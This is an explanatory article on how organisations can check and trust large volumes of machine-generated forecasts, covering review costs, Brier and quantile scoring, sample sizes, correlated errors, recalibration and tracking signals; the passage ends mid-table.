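# Verifying and trusting machine-generated forecasts at scale inside organisations

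## Why checking becomes the limit when forecasts are cheap

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet. It can be a number (a shop will sell 412 umbrellas next week), a range, or a probability from 0% to 100% that an event will happen. Once the outcome is known, the forecast is settled, and anyone who kept a copy can score it. A machine-generated forecast is one that software produces without a person writing it, and some organisations now produce far more of these than their staff could read.

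### Two kinds of machine-generated forecast

A time-series forecast extends a measured history, such as daily sales or the load on a server. Amazon forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products per day using past sales, weather patterns and holiday schedules. It uses the forecasts to decide where to place stock, such as sunscreen near Cape Cod in summer. An Amazon job advertisement describes them as "automatically consumed by systems that order, store, and route inventory". Abhishek Gupta, who directs forecasting in Amazon's supply-chain group, similarly told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that the system itself decides what to buy and where to keep it. So planners ordinarily don't read the forecast for a single product, such as one brand of sunscreen, before the order goes out.

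An event forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A manufacturer that ships through a single port might ask how likely the dockworkers are to strike before 1 March, and bring a shipment forward if the probability is high. Until recently, people made these forecasts. The best are called superforecasters and have a measured record of unusual accuracy. An LLM forecaster makes event forecasts using a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT), search tools, and a program that steers the research and combines the answers. In July 2026 the leading systems performed about as well as superforecasters on one ongoing test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

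Before relying on forecasting software, an organisation can test it on past or future events. A backtest uses past events with known outcomes. For example, testers can hide all sales after a chosen date, run the software on the earlier data and compare its forecasts with the actual sales. Backtesting language models is harder because the outcome may appear in a model's training text or in its search results, a fault that researchers call leakage. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, gives leakage as one reason to distrust backtests in which language models beat superforecasters. It recommends live tests, in which the software records its forecasts before the events happen.

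A flag is an automatic mark that sends a forecast to a person for review. An override is a change a person makes to a machine-generated forecast before anyone uses it.

### The bottleneck argument

Facebook had this problem before language models did much forecasting. In *Forecasting at Scale*, Taylor and Letham (2017) reported that computing and storing large numbers of forecasts was fairly easy. The difficulties were the variety of forecasting problems and "building trust in a large number of forecasts" after the software had produced them.

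Automation cuts the cost of an extra forecast to that of the computing, but a person still needs as long as before to read it. The outcome, which would show whether the forecast was any good, usually arrives after the decision that depended on it. An organisation with more forecasts than its staff have time to read must therefore act on most of them unread or ignore them. Which it does depends largely on where the forecasts go, since an ordering system that receives them directly uses them by default, while those sent to a manager's inbox are ignored unless the manager acts.

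Reviewing one million forecasts for five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. The table shows that quicker reviews help little.

| Forecasts to review | At ten seconds each | At five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 83 hours |
| 1 million | 2,800 hours | 83,000 hours |
| 100 million | 278,000 hours | 8.3 million hours |

A company that received a million new forecasts a day would need more than 10,000 people to read them all in an eight-hour day, at about five minutes each. In *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, Olavson (2019), who leads a forecasting team at Google, argues for human involvement in high-stakes, strategic forecasts, which are few.

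Reviewers also repeat one another's work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct and check it again, and none of them can judge its reliability by how plausible it looks. If a forecast goes to five departments, each has to review it from scratch unless the first reviewer's findings are passed on with it.

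Finance departments seem to have the same problem. Gartner's *AI Can Generate Forecasts Faster Than CFOs Can Act on Them* (2026) warns that companies have begun to update forecasts faster than finance chiefs can confidently interpret the changes. The article is weak evidence of how common this is, because it gives no figures and Gartner sells advice on the problem.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the general argument into a formal model. They write the cost of checking a task as

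c = w × t ÷ S

where w is the price of an expert's time, t is the feedback delay (how long the truth takes to show itself) and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay enters because the person who approved the work stays answerable for an error until it comes to light. Experience helps, since a seasoned expert can often guess how things will turn out without waiting, but experts who can do this charge more. The cost of automating a task, meanwhile, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. A firm will pay for a check only while c stays below what the check is worth to it. Where the software is cheap to run and the check costs more than that, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use the output unchecked, because each firm keeps the gain while others share the risk.

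The formula is a modelling assumption, and it fits some forecasts better than others. In the same model, any check that a machine can perform counts as machine work. Scoring settled forecasts is one such check, because a program can subtract each forecast from its outcome and average the errors. For next-day sales, t is one day, and a retailer can score a hundred million forecasts by the following evening without anyone reading one. The hours in the table matter much less there than where outcomes come late or the organisation has too few similar past forecasts to judge a new one by.

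Late outcomes are an even bigger problem when the software keeps changing, because a track record, the scored history of a forecaster's settled forecasts, can be out of date before it is long enough to prove much. Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave an example in an interview, *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. His company published a set of stock rankings in August 2025, and ten months later the portfolio looked extremely good. Schwarz said the result showed only that the method had been good ten months earlier, which most people no longer care about. He sells forecasts and has an interest in quicker forms of proof, but his customers face the same difficulty.

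### An eight-dollar forecast

Event forecasts have become cheap only recently. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described a trial of FutureSearch's LLM forecaster, which the company had offered him access to. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections like the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the software returned 7%, with a written explanation and 212 cited sources, for about $8. The explanation covered the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the project's tight timetable, the poor odds that people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the lack of routine cold surveillance in the US. According to Alexander, a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of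 dollars.

Checking the answer properly costs far more than $8. Spending five minutes on each source would take almost 18 hours and cost about $1,060 at an assumed $60 an hour. Alexander instead used a quicker check and asked other forecasters. Preseen, a rival LLM forecaster, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording. Such agreement makes a large error less likely, but all three may have relied on the same published material, and the outcome is fourteen years away.

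### Trust and justified reliance

Alexander seemed content with the 7%, but that doesn't settle whether he had grounds to rely on it. Research on automation has separated these questions for decades. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when things are uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust doesn't always lead to it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on AI for reasons other than trust, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them. A planner with 4,000 lines to approve before lunch will click through them whatever she thinks of the software. Her reliance is justified only if there is evidence that the software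 forecasts such lines well enough for her purpose.

People can go wrong by ignoring good forecasts or by acting on bad ones. Lee and See call these kinds of errors with automation disuse and misuse. In one of their examples, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

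More recent work uses the terms under-reliance and over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) define in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* as rejecting correct AI advice and accepting incorrect advice. They reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Even a high rate of agreement with the software is poor evidence of appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system will do well on average even if they cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

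These definitions need adjusting to fit forecasts. A single outcome cannot prove a probability right or wrong unless the probability is 0% or 100%. If the rate of colds does halve by 2040, that will not make 7% an incorrect forecast, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. The two errors therefore become giving a forecast less influence over a decision than the accuracy of similar forecasts warrants, or giving it more. At Amazon's scale, nobody has an attitude to any individual forecast. Somebody decided once that a whole class of forecasts should drive orders, so the reasons for relying on any one of them are the reasons for that decision.

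### Setting a forecast aside

Alexander also asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The low figures were unwelcome because the movement Alexander belongs to had put its money and energy into such a treaty. He set them aside, reasoning that LLM forecasters have proved themselves on questions like who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year, but not on questions like this one. He added that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI in the past. He was still uneasy, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the machines' forecasts the first time they really conflicted with his worldview.

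Alexander's reason is respectable, because a good record on one-year political questions is thin evidence about a treaty with no close precedent. But the same reason applies to the forecast that colds will be halved by 2040, and he didn't raise it there. His refusal would deserve more credit if he had set this limit before he saw the number and had applied it to the forecasts he liked.

Someone who rejects the forecast also needs another estimate to replace it. The lack of a track record makes the 1% less informative, but it doesn't make the treaty more likely. The replacement could be the rate at which rival powers have agreed to intrusive inspections of their weapons, or the forecasts of people with a track record on AI questions. Alexander's appeal to AI experts is a start, though he gives no probability of his own.

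He may not have needed to refuse. The 1% is the chance that the treaty will happen, but a funder wants to know how much its money would raise that chance and what the treaty would be worth. A project with a 1% chance of success can still be the best use of money if the stakes are high enough.

### The relevance objection

Some people who work with decision-makers think that this kind of mismatch is the main reason forecasts go unused, and that checking has little to do with it. The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, argues in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, for example, that forecasters supply precise answers to questions nobody in charge has asked. Senior officials often do not know which risks to look at, and a forecast cannot help them choose because someone has to pick the question before forecasting can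 start. People who build AI forecasting tools told the director that once a tool worked passably, its users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

This is the testimony of one insider, whose organisation runs the kind of workshops the essay favours. The essay also mentions that the UK government and a US intelligence agency each closed their internal forecasting markets. These closures are hard to interpret, since an organisation might shut a forecasting market because nobody could tell whether to believe its numbers or because nobody had a use for them.

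The two diagnoses lead to different predictions for an organisation that receives accurate forecasts. If checking is the limit, staff cannot tell that the forecasts are accurate, so use should rise once someone shows them a good track record, starting where outcomes arrive quickly. If relevance is the limit, the track record will change nothing. Managers will agree that the forecasts are excellent but carry on as before until they get to choose the questions. They may then find a use even for rough estimates with no track record. An organisation could test this by giving some teams well-scored forecasts on a standard list of questions and other teams unscored forecasts on questions they wrote themselves.

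The objection applies most strongly to event forecasts. Software can generate thousands of well-formed questions about events that affect no decision, and reviewing the answers wastes time, however careful the review. A retailer's forecast of next week's sunscreen demand is clearly relevant because the ordering system cannot run without it, so it only needs checking. Before anyone reads an event forecast, it makes sense to ask what the organisation would do differently if the number were twice as high.

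The Swift Centre's director also describes a use of probabilities that depends much less on their accuracy. Two people in a meeting each estimate the probability of a risk, discover that they are 40 percentage points apart, and begin to work out why. An unverified machine-generated forecast could start the same conversation, as long as the people in the meeting don't end up adopting its number for lack of a better one.

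## What a track record can prove: the theory of calibration and scoring

An organisation that acts on forecasts nobody has read relies on how earlier forecasts from the same software turned out. A single outcome can rarely prove a probability right or wrong, so statisticians give each forecast a penalty once its outcome is known and average the penalties over many forecasts.

### The Brier score and its parts

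The usual penalty for event forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It codes the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and compares it with the stated probability p:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and always right scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so two published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

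Suppose the true chance of an event is q. A forecaster who states p can then expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when p equals q, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. Stating 90% for an event with a 70% chance adds an average penalty of 0.04, while chance contributes 0.21. Track records need to be long because skill makes up such a small part of the score.

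Suppose forecasting software gives five shipments an 80% chance of arriving late and another five a 20% chance.

| Forecast | Shipments | Arrived late | Observed frequency | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The errors add up to 2.20, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.22. That number mixes several qualities, which a standard formula separates. With its abbreviations spelled out, the version in *Calibration in Context* (2026) is

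score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The shipments given an 80% chance of being late were late 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2, and those given 20% were late 20% of the time, so they have no gap. Squaring the gaps and averaging over the ten shipments gives a calibration error of 0.02. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Of all ten shipments, 40% were late. The two groups' frequencies of 60% and 20% each differ from that figure by 0.2, and averaging the squared differences gives a discrimination of 0.04. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Calibration error minus discrimination plus base uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24, which is again 0.22.

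A forecaster that gives each of the ten shipments a 40% chance of arriving late is perfectly calibrated if four of them do. But it has no discrimination, and its Brier score is 0.24. Its forecasts can't help a manager with one spare lorry decide which shipment to rescue. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that stating the base rate every time is the only way to be calibrated with no discrimination.

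Another forecaster gives 45% to the four shipments that turn out late and 35% to the six that arrive on time. Its calibration is terrible, yet it scores 0.19, better than the other two. Once the manager notices that the 45% shipments are late and the 35% shipments are on time, the forecasts separate the two groups perfectly. An ordering system that takes probabilities at face value would not make that correction. For such a system, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) offers a sensible minimum standard, which is that discrimination should exceed calibration error, so that the score is lower than the base uncertainty.

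Base uncertainty also makes a bare Brier score hard to interpret. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses a set of solar-flare forecasts with a base uncertainty of 0.211, so a score of 0.20 would be only slightly better than always stating the base rate. For events that happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% scores about 0.02. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran twelve versions of an LLM forecaster on 400 questions from a public benchmark. Some questions asked whether conflict in a region would increase tenfold, and a forecaster could score almost perfectly on those by always saying 0%. The choice of question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and the choice of version for less than 3%. A vendor that advertises a low Brier score may therefore have picked easy questions.

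The split needs care when the record is short. If one more of the five shipments given 80% had been late, the software's calibration error would have been zero, so the evidence that it is overconfident depends on a single shipment. Real forecasts also take many values (71%, 72%, 74%), which analysts have to group before they can compute a frequency. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that small changes to the group boundaries can change the results drastically, though less so with more data. A newer method, from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), derives the groups from the data, under the constraint that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

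### Ranges and quantities

Demand forecasts are usually numbers or ranges, so they need different scores. The simplest test of a range is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. If software issues 80% intervals, about 80% of actual sales should land within them.

Coverage has the same weakness as calibration. A shop could issue the same interval, drawn from last year's sales, every day of the year. About 80% of outcomes would fall inside it, but it wouldn't distinguish tomorrow from any other day. Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the misses. If sales exceed the top of the range on one day in five and never fall below the bottom, the coverage is exactly right, but a shop that stocks up to the top of the range will run out on those days.

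Quantile loss avoids both problems by scoring one end of the range at a time. A 90% quantile is a number that sales should stay at or below on 90% of days. If x is the forecast for a quantile at level τ, and y is what the shop sold, the penalty is

τ × (y − x) when sales reach or exceed the forecast

(1 − τ) × (x − y) when sales fall short of it

For a forecast of the 90% quantile, each umbrella of demand above the forecast adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each umbrella forecast beyond demand adds 0.1. These penalties suit a shop that loses nine times as much from a missed sale as from an unsold umbrella, which should therefore stock up to the 90% quantile.

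Suppose the shop sells 200 umbrellas on each of five dry days, 600 on each of four wet days, and 700 on a fifth wet day. One forecaster ignores the weather and gives 600 as the 90% quantile every day. Another gives 200 for dry days and 600 for wet ones. Sales stay within each forecast on nine of the ten days, so both have 90% coverage. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.1 × 400 on each dry day and 0.9 × 100 on the busiest day, an average of 29. The second is penalised only on the busiest day and averages 9. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that quantile scores split into calibration error, discrimination and base uncertainty, just as the Brier score does. Base uncertainty here is 29, and the first forecaster has no calibration error and no discrimination. The second has discrimination of 25 and calibration error of 5, which gives 29 − 25 + 5 = 9. The calibration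 error arises because sales stay within 600 on only four of the five wet days, and a calibrated 90% quantile for wet days would be 700.

Quantile loss is measured in units of the product, so a few bestsellers can dominate an average over a whole catalogue. Dividing each product's loss by the loss of a benchmark forecast, such as one that repeats last week's sales, puts all products on the same scale.

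### How many forecasts are enough

An organisation usually wants to know whether new software beats the forecasts it already has. The best way to find out is to put the same questions to both, subtract one score from the other on each question, and average the differences. Hard questions then hurt both sides equally and mostly cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which for the usual settings reduces to

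n = (2.8 × SD ÷ difference)²

SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which measures how much they vary from question to question. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table assumes an SD of 0.15.

| Brier difference to detect | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
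| 0.03 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

Halving the difference in score quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A difference of 0.01 is the average penalty for being ten percentage points off on every question, and a company that settles 20 questions a month would need more than seven years to detect it.

The assumed SD is realistic for forecasters of clearly different quality. According to the blog post *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, telling an ideal forecaster (Brier score 0.167) from a middling one (0.196) takes about 200 questions, and putting those figures into the formula gives an SD close to 0.15. Similar forecasters have a much smaller SD, but the gap between their scores is also smaller. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether language models could improve on forecasts from prediction markets, crowds and statistical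 models. On its own, the best language model scored 25% worse than those forecasts, but combining the two kinds of forecast still improved the score by about 3%. A weaker forecaster can help if its disagreements tend to correct the stronger one's errors, for example by giving a lower probability when the market's is too high. The gain was only about 0.0025 in Brier score, so confirming it takes about 1,800 separate events, even with an SD of just 0.038.

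Short tests can therefore mislead in either direction. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether LLM forecasters improve after deliberating with one another, using 202 questions. It measured a different penalty, log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Deliberation reduced log loss by 0.020 when the models shared the same information and by 0.022 when each had different information. Only the first result was statistically significant, because the differences varied twice as much in the second setting. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that deliberation works in one setting and fails in the other, even though the gains were almost identical.

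A poor score is also weak evidence when the record is short. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* simulated 64 yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Even if the crowd's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, the crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

### Why volume alone does not supply the evidence

A retailer that settles a million forecasts a day can still face this difficulty, because the formula counts independent forecasts, and forecasts for the same day share many causes of error. When a recession begins, customers cut back on sofas, restaurant meals and holidays together, and forecasts for thousands of products come out too high in the same month. Similarly, if a warehouse's sales data fail to reach the database one night, the software will treat the missing figures as weak demand and under-forecast everything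 the warehouse sells.

Correlation measures how far errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of r between every pair, their average is only as reliable as an average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. It follows from adding up variances. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, but whatever they share remains, however many forecasts go into it.

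| Correlation between errors | Worth of 1,000 forecasts | Worth of 1 million forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.05, too weak to see on a chart, 1,000 forecasts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the next 999,000 add almost nothing. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. If the shared causes last about a quarter, the retailer gains the equivalent of 20 independent forecasts each quarter and needs 22 years to reach 1,760. At a correlation of 0.001, it would need two quarters. Because the effective number depends so much on r, an organisation should estimate r from its own records before citing the size of its database as evidence.

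Comparing the old and new software on the same outcomes reduces the problem of correlated errors. A recession makes both sets of forecasts worse, so the differences between their scores are usually less correlated than the scores themselves. The exception is a shock that only one of them can handle. If only the new software uses news reports, it may score better on 50,000 products in the month a port closes, but those results would be good evidence about only that one closure.

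Miller's remedy is to group questions that share a cause and calculate the margin of error from the groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this margin was three times as wide as the naive calculation had suggested, which is equivalent to losing eight out of every nine questions. Forecasting records need the same treatment. Murphy's test drew 200 questions from data series, such as share prices and temperatures, and produced 591 outcomes because it checked many questions on several dates. A firm that asks its software every Monday whether a project will finish by December collects up to 52 forecasts in a year, all settled by a single outcome.

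Asking the same software the same question repeatedly adds even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 problems that call for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The errors in a single model's answers to the same question had a typical correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65. These were fairly small models working without search, so the exact figures will not carry over to the best LLM forecasters. Averaging can still remove some random noise. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues report that averaging ten runs of their LLM forecaster improved its score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. But when ten runs agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

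### Calibration within groups

Suppose a company's software gives a 70% chance to each of 200 events, 100 in sales and 100 in engineering. If 90 of the sales events and 50 of the engineering events happen, the rate for the whole company is 140 out of 200, or 70%, and the software looks perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts were 20 points too low for sales and 20 points too high for engineering.

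Murphy, for example, found that his forecaster tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Outside forecasting, *BALAR* (2026) describes a question-answering system that was overconfident on one set of problems and underconfident on another. Pooling forecasts across horizons can hide errors in the same way, if forecasts for next week are underconfident and forecasts for next year are overconfident.

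Calibration needs to be checked separately in each probability range because the Brier score barely changes when probabilities near zero are miscalibrated. Say the software gives each of 1,000 suppliers a 2% chance of failing this year, and 40 fail instead of the expected 20. The calibration error is (0.04 − 0.02)², or 0.0004, which rounds to zero at two decimal places, but the company would have to replace twice as many suppliers as it had planned for.

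Checking calibration separately for every department, horizon and probability range soon leaves too few forecasts in each group to judge. Suppose a company has 2,000 settled forecasts, all at 70% for simplicity. Dividing them evenly among ten departments, five horizons and four regions gives 200 groups of ten. In a group of ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer events happen about 15% of the time, so around 30 of the 200 groups would look badly overconfident through luck alone. Calibration is even harder to check for rare events. Among 100 suppliers that each have a 2% chance of failing, four or more will fail about 14% of the time even when the forecasts are right.

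Most analysts compromise by pooling. They estimate each group's figure as a weighted average of its own record and the record of all groups together, and the group's own record gains weight as it grows. Tiwari and colleagues use a weight of

n ÷ (n + 50)

where n is the number of settled forecasts in the group. They apply it to the rules for combining forecasts from different sources, but it works equally well for frequencies. If a department has ten settled forecasts at 70% and five of the events happened, its own 50% gets a weight of one-sixth. Should the company-wide frequency be 70%, the pooled estimate is 67%. With 200 settled forecasts and the same 50%, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 54%.

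Pooling protects against overreacting to luck, but it also delays the response when a group really is different. The 50 is a judgement about how alike the groups are, and a company whose departments have little in common should choose a smaller number. A new department with unusual work will get the company's average for a while, whether or not it fits. Its head should know that the figure comes mostly from other departments' forecasts.

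### Recalibration by Platt scaling

If software is consistently overconfident, a formula fitted to its past errors can correct the next forecast. The most common is Platt scaling:

p′ = logistic(a + b × logit p)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the logistic function turns the result back into a probability. A program chooses a and b to fit the settled forecasts as closely as possible. The number b moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it, and a raises or lowers all of them.

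If software's forecasts are too extreme, the fit might give b = 0.5 and a = 0. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20. Halving the logit gives 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1, so the corrected forecast is 75%. When software is too cautious, b is greater than 1. Alur and colleagues think language models tend to hedge towards 50%, perhaps because of how developers train them to please users, and they set b to the square root of 3, about 1.73. That turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%.

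Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the average Brier score of the bots in its forecasting tournaments by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Neither gain is likely to be luck. The gain on binary questions is about what a forecaster would get from removing an error of 13 percentage points from every forecast, which is a lot for a correction that has two fitted numbers and costs almost nothing to run.

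Other results are less consistent. Alur and colleagues improved their score from 0.1140 to 0.1071 by fitting the correction to other questions from the same benchmark, but fitting it to a different benchmark improved the score only to 0.1104, about half the gain. Murphy found no clear overall benefit for a forecaster built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient to a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and its score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Making forecasts more extreme helps when they are too cautious but does harm when they are already extreme enough, so an organisation should fit the correction to its own forecaster's record instead of copying a correction fitted to another.

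A company should also test the correction on forecasts that were not used to fit it. Murphy warns that his own test may overstate how well the method works, because the fitting data included forecasts for other dates on the same question. Tiwari and colleagues follow a stricter procedure that a company could copy. They go through the record in date order, fit each correction only to outcomes already known at the time, and make no correction until they have 150 usable past forecasts.

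Recalibration cannot repair poor discrimination. As long as b is positive, Platt scaling never changes the order of the forecasts, so the shipment ranked third most likely to be late stays third. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling cut the Brier score of one set of forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129. The area under the curve, which is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, stayed at 0.723. The forecaster that gave every shipment a 40% chance gains nothing, because the formula's only input is the forecast, so it gives every shipment the same new forecast.

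Moving forecasts further from 50% also increases the penalty for those on the wrong side of it. With b at 1.73 and a at 0, a forecast of 40% becomes 33%, and if the event happens, the penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.45. Alur and colleagues therefore treat better research as the main way to improve forecasts, and recalibration as a finishing step.

A correction can also go out of date. In the example of the ten shipments, those given an 80% chance of being late were late 60% of the time, so a manager might correct 80% to 60%. If a port strike then makes 90% of such shipments late, the calibration error for that group is 0.09 with the correction and 0.01 without it. A new version of the forecasting software can also make the correction outdated, even if nothing else changes. Fitting the correction only to recent forecasts reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases, and during a strike most of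 those cases share a single cause.

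## Which forecasts deserve a person's time: the theory of flags and review

A good track record shows that a group of forecasts is reliable on average, but it doesn't show which one of today's million forecasts is based on a corrupted sales file. A person could spot that fault in a minute, but nobody has time to open every forecast.

For this purpose, a forecast is bad if a competent reviewer with enough time would change it substantially. This doesn't depend on whether the forecast comes true, so a careless guess is bad even if it turns out to be right.

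### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a forecast is bad and L the loss from acting on a bad one. A reviewer whose time costs c repairs a bad forecast with probability r, but spoils a good one with probability s, which does harm H. Using the forecast unread costs pL on average. Reviewing it first costs

c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)sH

because the reviewer fails to repair some bad forecasts and spoils some good ones. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

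p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × s × H

The left side is the expected saving from repairs, and the right side is the reviewer's time plus the expected harm of spoiling a good forecast. The table applies the rule to two cases with invented figures and assumes that a spoiled forecast does as much damage as a bad one.

| | Tomorrow's umbrella sales in one shop | Data-centre capacity in four years |
|---|---|---|
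| Chance the forecast is bad | 5% | 20% |
| Loss if the company uses a bad one | $20 | $20 million |
| Chance a reviewer repairs it | 50% | 25% |
| **Expected saving** | **$0.50** | **$1 million** |
| Reviewers' time at $60 an hour | $5 (5 minutes) | $36,000 (600 hours) |
| Chance of spoiling a good forecast | 5% | 5% |
| Expected harm from spoiling | $0.95 | $800,000 |
| **Expected cost of review** | **$5.95** | **$836,000** |

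The umbrella forecast is worth reviewing only if something raises its chance of being bad above about 55%. The data-centre forecast is only just worth reviewing, and the time reviewers spend has little effect on that result. If they spoiled slightly more than 6% of good forecasts instead of 5%, the company would do better not to review it. The company can learn the actual rate only from the record of its past overrides.

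The second case resembles one Olavson describes at Google, which plans data-centre capacity years ahead because land, utilities and buildings take so long. He judges human involvement by the return on people's time, which is low when software updates a forecast often. He sees no time for human review when updates come daily.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill all differ.

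The threshold for review can depend on the direction of the forecast. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough each day to harm salmon. They treated a missed dangerous day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "dangerous" only if that chance is above 33%. A retailer that loses far more from empty shelves than from surplus stock should likewise be quicker to review low demand forecasts than high ones.

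Applying the rule requires estimates for individual forecasts. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) stress that good automation depends on estimating both the machine's error and the person's, case by case. Companies with many settled forecasts can use an old method to estimate the machine's error.

### Tracking signals

Tracking signals detect one-sided errors, where forecasts are repeatedly too low or too high. They date from the computerised stock-control systems of around the 1960s, many of which used exponential smoothing. This method moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure. If it moves a tenth of the way each day and demand rises by 20 units and stays there, the forecast is still about 12 units too low after five days.

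D. W. Trigg published a widely used version in 1964. After each outcome, a program updates two averages, with α setting the weight on the newest error:

smoothed error = α × error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed error

smoothed absolute error = α × |error| + (1 − α) × previous smoothed absolute error

The signal is the size of the average error divided by the average absolute error. Positive and negative errors cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the signal stays near 0 when the forecasts are unbiased. If every error has the same sign, it rises towards 1. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* gives a limit of 0.5 for an α of 0.1, and 0.74 for an α of 0.2.

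In the next table, the software forecasts 100 umbrellas every day and demand rises on day 5. The smoothed error starts at 0, the smoothed absolute error starts at 10, and α is 0.1.

| Day | Sales | Error | Smoothed error | Smoothed absolute error | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | +8 | 0.80 | 9.80 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88 | −12 | −0.48 | 10.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 110 | +10 | 0.57 | 10.02 | 0.06 |
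| 4 | 94 | −6 | −0.09 | 9.62 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 120 | +20 | 1.92 | 10.65 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 112 | +12 | 2.93 | 10.79 | 0.27 |
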